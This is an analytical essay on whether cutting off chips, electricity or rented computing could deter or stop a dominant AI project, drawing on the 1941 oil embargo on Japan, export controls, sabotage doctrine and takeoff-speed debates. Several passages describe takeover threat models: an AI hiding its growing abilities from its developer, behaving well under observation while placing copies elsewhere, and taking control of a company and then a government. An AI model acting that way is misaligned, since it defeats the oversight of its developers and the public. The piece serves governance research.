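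A threat to cut off an AI system that is working against outsiders would mainly give it a reason to behave well under observation and to place copies elsewhere. Outsiders have to announce what they will do if they want to deter a government, but if they discover such an AI system, they have good reason to say nothing until they can cut off every copy they know of.

### Japan's oil in 1941

The best-known case of a cutoff that ended in an attack is the American oil embargo on Japan. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan then needed American permission to pay for anything it bought there.

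Record argues that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and tighten the supply when he chose, because he expected a complete embargo to drive Japan into the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. But officials at the State and Treasury departments refused every licence. When Roosevelt discovered this, he let their decision stand, and Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. According to a 1941 U.S. State Department memorandum, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Indies.

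Japan's leaders disagreed about how long their oil would last. Record puts the stock at 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less in a major war. On 6 September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, said that it would run out by the following June or July even with strict limits on civilian use. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo said that the military's oil would last two years. The naval-affairs site CIMSEC reports a stockpile of about 54 million barrels, including 29 million for the navy, and consumption of more than 32 million in 1941. At that rate the stock would have lasted about 20 months.

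Japan attacked Pearl Harbor long before that oil would have run out. By 7 December, 134 days after the freeze, Japan would have used only about a fifth of it. *The Decision for War*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes commanders pressing to set a date for war because oil was running down while the United States reinforced the Philippines. The navy also feared that by March 1942 American naval strength would make its plan extremely hazardous. At a meeting on 29 November, former premier Fumimaro Konoe asked why Japan could not live with broken trade relations without going to war. Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment".

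Washington also wanted major concessions before it would end the embargo. Japan would have to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from Indochina and China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Many Japanese leaders believed that if they accepted, the Americans would ask for more, perhaps withdrawal from Manchuria and then Korea. The two governments came close to a smaller deal. American officials drafted a three-month truce in which Japan would leave southern Indochina and receive some cotton and oil for civilian use. China protested bitterly, Churchill supported the Chinese, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull left the truce out of his reply on 26 November. An embargo that several countries impose together can be harder to relax than one country's embargo.

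Historians disagree about how much the embargo caused. Record blames the threat of economic ruin and Japanese pride, though he regards Japan's aggression in Asia as the root cause. Lehmann (2009) argues that officials did not go further than their government intended, and that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy since just after the First World War. Others look for the turning point before July. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) quotes the historian David Van Reybrouck as writing that Japan's oil talks with the Dutch colony failed on 17 June. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, leaders in Tokyo concluded that they would need the Indies' oil even at the risk of war with the United States. Nakagawa, who studies Roosevelt's side, places the points of no return in September 1940, when Japan joined Germany and Italy,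 and June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

The embargo therefore probably didn't create Japan's wish to seize the Indies. Its effect on the timing is much clearer, since commanders cited shrinking oil stocks when they demanded a decision. A state AI programme that was refused new chips would be in a similar position. It could keep using the chips it had already installed, so the refusal might take about two years to constrain it, and during that time its leaders would know that their lead was shrinking.

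However, Japan could hope to capture oil fields to replace the oil it had lost. A company could not capture anything, and a state that captured Taiwan's chip factories would still need their engineers, as well as machine servicing and materials from abroad, so it would have less to gain than Japan did.

### Stockpiling before controls take effect

Chinese companies responded to American controls much less dramatically, by buying early. In May 2020 the United States barred foreign chipmakers from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but gave them 120 days to deliver chips already in production. Huawei used the time to stock up. It had enough chips to keep making network equipment, which needs relatively few, but its phone business collapsed. The company's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand,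 Honor. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC.

The Dutch controls on chip machinery gave buyers even longer to prepare. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023, when the government announced its plans, to 46% in the third, when the controls took effect. ASML said it was filling orders from 2022 and earlier, so the rush to beat the deadline may account for only part of the rise. Chinese buyers had also prepared before there was any deadline. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the American export rules of October 2022.

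Advance warning of a cutoff would greatly help a project that is growing quickly. If its chip stock triples every year, six months' notice lets it add 73% to that stock without buying faster than usual. If 9% of the chips then failed each year, the stock would take almost six years to shrink back to its size at the time of the warning. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt American controls, which would give Chinese chipmakers a similar opportunity to buy machines.

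Outsiders therefore face a conflict between deterring a project and stopping it. A threat has to be public to change the project's behaviour, but a public threat also gives the project time to prepare. Outsiders lose less by giving warning before they cut off electricity or rented computing, because both are much harder to store than chips.

### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists propose threatening to break the project's equipment instead of refusing to supply it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the theory that Delaney examines. They expect states to act out of fear that a rival might dominate them or lose control of its superintelligence. Their example escalation ladder runs from spying to war.

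| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

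This ladder does not include refusing to sell chips. A state would do this openly and without physical damage, so it could come before overt sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the standoff from becoming a war. States would tell each other what each step of escalation involves, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would also agree not to shield their data centres from attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long, and a rival might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

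The proposal relies on the fear that Fearon describes, but this fear does not always lead to an attack, even between nuclear rivals. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States attacked neither country.

Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react, and that a project could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A rival would also need inspections to see whether the project had crossed the line, but it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack. Arnold's argument that states can't observe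 each other's progress supports this doubt.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. But everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas AI has taken over research gradually.

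It is unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat, or whether it would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. MIRI adds that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

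Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can work without stopping a project, because the threat of it forces a rival to spend money on protection. They add that a rival that accepts those costs and refuses to negotiate has revealed its intentions. This is a fair defence of using sabotage to slow a project, but they thereby concede most of MIRI's point about stopping one. They also assume that outsiders can tell whether a project is protecting itself out of ambition or fear.

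The dispute about stability comes back to the commitment problem. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that giving up its AI programme is about as bad for a state as having a rival destroy it. A state facing that choice has little reason to comply. Wildeford and Delaney describe another strategy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack, strengthen its data centres and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination. If Washington chose it, the threat of sabotage would have led to the secrecy and fortification that MAIM's designers want to avoid.

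Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They argue that states would spy, panic and perhaps attack even without a doctrine, and that agreed steps and inspections would at least make them more predictable. This is convincing if both sides adopt the agreed steps and inspections along with the threats. A state that adopts only the threats frightens its rival more without reassuring it.

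Barnett and Scher (2025), in MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that stability would require states to detect a dangerous project and respond before it could break out. States could gain time by dismantling data centres and chip plants, as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. Security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists yet poor enough to let rival governments see in and interfere. Even then, a country could lose control of an AI system it had built for commercial reasons.

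### When a threat deters and when it provokes

The earlier condition for deterrence, $qL > G$, compared the project's expected loss from a cutoff with its gain from pressing on, but left out what happens if the project complies. Let $q_0$ be the chance that outsiders cut it off anyway, and $D$ the cost of meeting their demands. The threat deters only if

$$(q - q_0)\,L > G + D .$$

Suppose a cutoff would cost the project $100 billion, pressing on would gain it $30 billion, and compliance would cost $10 billion, so complying means giving up $40 billion. If the project expects a 70% chance of a cutoff when it refuses and 10% when it complies, complying reduces its expected loss from a cutoff by $60 billion, and it complies. If the chance when it complies is 40%, the reduction is only $30 billion, and it refuses. The outsiders are just as likely to carry out their threat in both cases, but in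 the second, obeying does too little to protect the project. It then has strong reason to prepare for the cutoff or try to prevent it by force.

Agreeing on clear triggers in advance saves time and also widens the gap between $q$ and $q_0$, because a project that avoids the triggers can expect outsiders to leave it alone. If a trigger is vague, outsiders could decide that a project has met it even when the project has done nothing new.

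Limited demands reduce $D$. Inspections and a cap on the size of training runs would let a company keep its business and a state keep its programme. In 1941 Washington asked Japan to give up its conquests in China, which almost none of Japan's leaders would consider. A draft truce that asked for less never reached them. Demands also have to stay limited. If the project expects each concession to lead to another, as Tokyo did, it will count the later ones as part of what it loses by making the first.

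A safe way to comply reduces $q_0$. Outsiders could agree in advance to resume supplies on the day inspectors confirm that the project has met the terms, so that coalition members would not each have to decide again. The stronger side can also make itself less threatening. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, and that European powers that won territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. A country with a leading AI project could similarly put part of its computing in data centres under other governments' control, or give those governments switches of the kind Davidson suggests.

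The risk also depends on how quickly the cutoff takes effect. A refusal to sell chips would give a state programme's leaders time to look for a way out, as Japan's leaders did when their oil was cut off. A cutoff of rented computing or electricity leaves little time to respond once it begins, but the project may act beforehand if it sees the cutoff coming and has no acceptable way to prevent it. Outsiders who control only chips or machines do best to make a modest demand early, while the project is still growing and has more to gain from new supplies than from a fight.

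## Why do sudden-takeover and gradual-takeoff views disagree about physical leverage?

An early, modest demand is useful only if outsiders have time to make it. People who expect a sudden takeover doubt that outsiders will have that time, while people who expect a gradual takeoff think the early stage could last for years. Both sides mostly agree about what an AI project has to buy today, but they disagree about how long it will have to keep buying and whether anyone would notice in time to refuse to sell.

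### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001) argues that futurists expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Human cells make most of what they need, and small tribes once did too, so people tend to picture the future as similar independent units. But modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. A shop sells goods from far away, which contain parts from other distant places, and the benefits of specialising vastly outweigh the cost of transport.

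One of Hanson's examples is a "local singularity", in which a small country or a large company makes a sudden advance, uses it to make further advances, and grows strong enough to take over everything. He thought this could work only if the growth were quick enough, and quiet enough at first, that nobody could stop it. The group's technological progress would also have to depend only on its own discoveries, and that progress alone would have to be enough to take over the world. He knew of no technology like that. Designing smaller chips, for instance, keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on it.

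Hanson thought very fast growth was possible. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years before the Industrial Revolution and every 15 years in the century before he wrote. Growth became about 200 times faster at the first change and 67 times faster at the second. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between one and three months. But he expected the world's regions to grow together, because each region's advances depend on those of the others.

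He also accepted that self-sufficiency is physically possible, but he claimed that people will seldom choose it, just as they haven't bothered to build self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica. That is a good reason to expect a company seeking profit to keep trading, as AI companies have done so far. The argument is weaker for a state programme that would accept being poorer in return for safety from a cutoff, or for an AI system whose suppliers have already refused to serve it.

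### The 2008 debate

In November 2008, during a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson reposted parts of the essay on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected an AI able to improve itself to become far more capable than people within weeks or hours. He thought it would then probably develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Such machines could make their own solar cells and use ordinary matter as raw material, so their owner would hardly need suppliers.

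Yudkowsky, in *Total Nano Domination*, agreed with much of Hanson's case as it applied to ordinary computing. A company that used its software to write better software would still buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. Because it could not improve either itself, its gains would compound only in the work it did in-house. He guessed that if someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because computing relies on chip factories. A nanofactory with a library of designs might have been enough, because it could copy itself.

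Yudkowsky also described how nanotechnology might arrive without making anyone dominant. Machines might at first make 25% of themselves, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. Rival countries would pass these stages at about the same time. Even the first group to build fully self-copying machines would need to design weapons before it could use its lead.

That last outside chip would give suppliers less leverage than it seems to. Suppose each new factory needs one and the project makes everything else itself. Starting from one factory, a stockpile of 1,000 chips would let the project double its number of factories about ten times. If suppliers refused to sell more, they would stop the project only after it had grown about 1,000-fold.

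Hanson replied that automated production need not be local. Each group could automate one step and ship its output to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its own hard calculations, although sending them to a distant specialised machine would cost very little. He admitted that this proved nothing. Today the largest AI models run in remote data centres that their developers often rent, so the computing example now supports Hanson's view.

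Hanson found the speed hardest to accept. An AI that doubled its ability in an hour would be growing far faster than past trends suggested. An hour is also much shorter than the lead one research team usually has over another, or the time others need to react. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would still hold if the jump took two years. Hanson then observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented.

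By that point the two views differed over how soon outsiders would notice. Suppose outsiders have 24 months to act. If they notice after 12 months and agree on a response within another 11, they can still cut off the electricity, but refusing to supply chips would be useless if it took 24 months to have an effect. If they notice only after 24 months, nothing works. The record from 2026 partly supports each view, since outsiders learned of the attack on Hugging Face within days but got an independent measurement of Anthropic's acceleration only after more than a year.

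Their other disagreement was about sharing. Hanson warned that people can see any big technology as a war that one side must win, and that if enough of them see it that way, it becomes one. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on the technology itself:

- Progress might be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets.
- It might be steep enough that a leader dominates only if the participants stop sharing.
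- There might be sudden jumps that let a leader dominate even if everyone had been sharing until then.

He put nanotechnology in the middle case and AI in the last. In the middle case, a cutoff could help by depriving the leader of everyone else's progress, or backfire by ending the exchange that kept any one participant from pulling ahead.

### Secret preparation and visible growth

Secrecy is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". In one of its scenarios, an AI system hides its growing abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only once it is strong enough to stop hiding. Such a takeover would look sudden to outsiders even if the preparation had taken years, and the system's own developer would keep supplying it with electricity throughout that time.

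Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up Hanson's side in 2018, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before anyone builds one strong enough to take over, so the leader would face rivals with systems nearly as good. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

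Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on a chart and still take people by surprise. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The two steps are the same size on a logarithmic chart, so outsiders who tracked the line perfectly might still see little reason to act until the final year.

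### Kokotajlo's argument that a short lead could be enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance above 30% that one AI project or one AI system would gain the ability to dominate.

He began with history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. To compare their strength, he borrowed chess players' Elo ratings, in which a player who is $D$ points ahead wins with probability

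$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} .$$

Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, a lead that gives a 91% chance of winning. He reasoned that if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been.

A project could build such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, by using all the ideas that others published and keeping its own secret. A reader of Overcoming Bias had already made a similar point to Hanson in 2008. The reader worried less about isolated groups than about companies such as Google, which use what the rest of the world produces without sharing everything they build.

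Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to speed up along with research, because people would still spy and gossip at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A project also wouldn't have to sell its secrets to survive, since investors and parent companies had let AI companies lose money for years.

He also considered whether other countries could unite against the leader and deny it their technology. He replied that sharing AI research would be harder than organising an embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that managed it would be another project that might dominate. This reply addresses a coalition that tries to out-research the leader, but not one that refuses to sell it chips or electricity. The leader in his scenario also depends on investors,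 a parent company or a government to fund it for about five years, and any of them could stop paying.

### The mistake he found

Kokotajlo later withdrew one of the main steps. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has $G$ more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains $v$ ideas a year, the lead in years is

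$$T = \frac{G}{v} .$$

A project that is 300 ideas ahead of a rival gaining 100 a year has a three-year lead. If the rival starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would have to be 3,000 ideas ahead.

He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only a little and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

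Kokotajlo concluded that dominance becomes less likely the more widely research is spread, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. He thought it could gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, without having to defeat it in a war. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems would have taken control of the company first. With the government on the project's side, outsiders would lose their fastest cutoffs, because that government is the one that could order them.

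Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, though he did not expect a company to do so. So gradual growth gives outsiders more time, but they could still lose if they let the leader keep growing.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

Davidson's paper for Forethought, which the earlier discussion of economic dominance mentioned, works out when growth alone could put one country beyond the reach of the rest. He assumes that AI and robots can do all work, so that output can pay for more workers as well as more machines. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets bigger. In his example, output follows

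$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t} ,$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting size and $k$ sets the pace. Take two economies of size 60 and 40 that don't trade. By the time the formula sends the larger one to infinity, the smaller one has only tripled. Real economies would run into limits first, but by then the larger one could be producing almost everything.

If countries trade, what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone had the same AI and the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest by itself. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly get there by leading in AI. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United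 States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Davidson then considers physical dependence. If trade stopped, the United States would have to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could make more chips. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The United States would still have more than half of world output and would go on to outgrow the others. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a trade deal that the United States could dictate because it was able to walk away.

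How long the loss would last depends on how fast the economy grows. If a cutoff reduced output to a third of its previous level, recovery would take about 1.6 doublings. That is 48 years at the 30-year doubling time Davidson gives for recent history, 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. A cutoff that would be ruinous today could therefore become a brief setback. But this assumes that the cutoff doesn't also slow later growth. A country that lost access to new lithography machines and had no replacement might lose much of that growth too.

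The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that others would copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, included a graph that made similar systems much easier to build. Because most factories are abroad, American companies would also compete to sell AI that told German workers how to make better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. An alliance against authoritarian states or a small group that had seized power might do that.

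A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month during a nine-month lead, it would reach $512 trillion. If it doubled only once a year, it would have $1.7 trillion. Davidson at first bet against monthly doubling, but later decided it was more plausible than he had thought, because the company would have much better AI by the end of a software intelligence explosion than he had assumed.

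### ASML's bargaining position

In an online debate with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson had overestimated how fast others could copy a leader's technology. If one country's research ran 100 times faster, people elsewhere would still take about as long as they do now to buy a new product, dismantle it and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because a project run by AI systems would have no employees for a spy to recruit.

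Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if the copiers' AI were nearly as good, but he expected them to be months behind. Davidson estimated that, in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lag could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, and conceded that copying might then be too slow.

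The two men therefore agreed about much of the software side but still disagreed about ASML. Davidson argued that the leading project would progress much faster by working with ASML and TSMC than by replacing them. Hacking would not obtain all of their knowledge, because some of it is on computers with no internet connection and in employees' heads. ASML could demand a large share of the profits and, if refused, wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

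Kokotajlo thought the leader would find a way around ASML. It could steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire away its engineers, or outbid it for its suppliers' output, and then build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson expected building the machines to take many months, because ASML had built up its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest point was that the leader might sabotage its rivals, which could leave ASML with no other project to wait for.

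ASML's leverage therefore depends on having another customer as well as a monopoly. If a rival is six months behind, refusing to supply the leader costs ASML half a year of the leader's business. If no rival is in sight, ASML loses that business altogether, and it would refuse only if it feared the project or its government ordered it to.

Kokotajlo said that a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start, unless it faced a military attack or an extremely strong embargo or blockade. He added that even an embargo might fail, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material an advanced robot economy needs to get started. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanomachines within three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%, but would still have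 bet against a company outgrowing the world.

### What each view assumes

These writers did not use the four times in the inequality, so the table translates what they argued.

| View | Notice time | Coordination time | Binding time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Short, because growth involves trade that others can see | Long delays are tolerable | Short, because isolation is costly | Decades, and may never close |
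| Christiano | Years of visible change come first | Several years available | Can be long | Several years |
| Davidson, on a country | Short, because much of the growth happens abroad | Suppliers can coordinate with the runner-up | Months or years while the leader replaces its suppliers | Years, unless it stops others copying |
| Kokotajlo, in 2019 | Long, because leading projects stop publishing | Long, because sharing research is hard | Barely considered | About five years or less |
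| Kokotajlo, replying to Davidson | Leaks dry up as AI replaces staff | Hard, because the leader can buy off or sabotage others | Probably longer than the window | About six months |
| Bostrom | Lasts until the AI acts openly | Starts too late | Irrelevant by then | As long as the secret preparation |
| Yudkowsky | Possibly as long as the window | No time for it | Irrelevant once the AI has nanotechnology | Hours or weeks, perhaps two years |

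Which cutoffs work depends on the length of the window. In the earlier example, a power cut took effect in month 5 and a chip refusal in month 29. If the window is shorter than 5 months, no cutoff works. Between 5 and 29 months, outsiders can still succeed by cutting off electricity or rented computing. Beyond 29 months, refusing chips works too. Christiano's several years would allow either kind of cutoff, Kokotajlo's six months would leave barely enough time for a power cut, and Yudkowsky's weeks would be too short for either.

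How long outsiders keep their leverage depends on how quickly much better thinking can replace factories, machines and the unwritten knowledge of the people who run them. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about this, so they could both imagine a millionfold software lead and still disagree about ASML's leverage. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about self-sufficient AI is about much the same question. If replacing those things takes years, outsiders keep their leverage even after an intelligence explosion, but if it takes weeks, they soon lose it.

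Secrecy is a separate assumption. In Bostrom's scenario, a project could escape a cutoff even if it needed suppliers for another decade.

### Evidence that would favour one side

Much of the evidence available today fits both views. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to look fairly ordinary until shortly before a takeover, so the lack of a boom hardly counts against him. It doesn't count much against Christiano either, as long as nobody has built AI powerful enough to take over. If world output grew 19% a year while no project was dominant, that would be strong evidence for Christiano.

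The gap between leaders and followers is more informative in the short run. Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. If research doubled in speed and the lag fell to three or four months, the followers would probably still be drawing on the same public ideas as the leaders. If the lag stayed at seven months, the leaders' advantage in ideas would have doubled, which is what we would expect if they were keeping most of their discoveries to themselves. The gap also reflects access to chips, so it would be better to compare companies that can all buy them freely.

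Attempts to replace ASML's machines would test Davidson's and Kokotajlo's positions most directly. China has been trying to build its own chip machinery for years. If a group using advanced AI did it in months, with few failed prototypes, that would strongly support Kokotajlo's view. If AI produced good designs quickly but engineers still needed years to make them work reliably, that would support Davidson and Hanson. Another test would be whether AI companies spent a growing or shrinking share of their budgets on things other firms make. A company that became much better at research but still had to buy more from others each year would fit Hanson's prediction.

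To assess secrecy, people could look at how long important advances stay inside a company. In a roadmap called *AI 2040*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo now recommends that the United States and China be extremely open with each other about AI research. If this openness let the two governments regularly learn of each other's advances within weeks, Hanson's hope of catching a two-year takeoff halfway through would look much more reasonable. It would be less useful for detecting an AI system that hid its abilities from its own developer, because the developer would have nothing to report.
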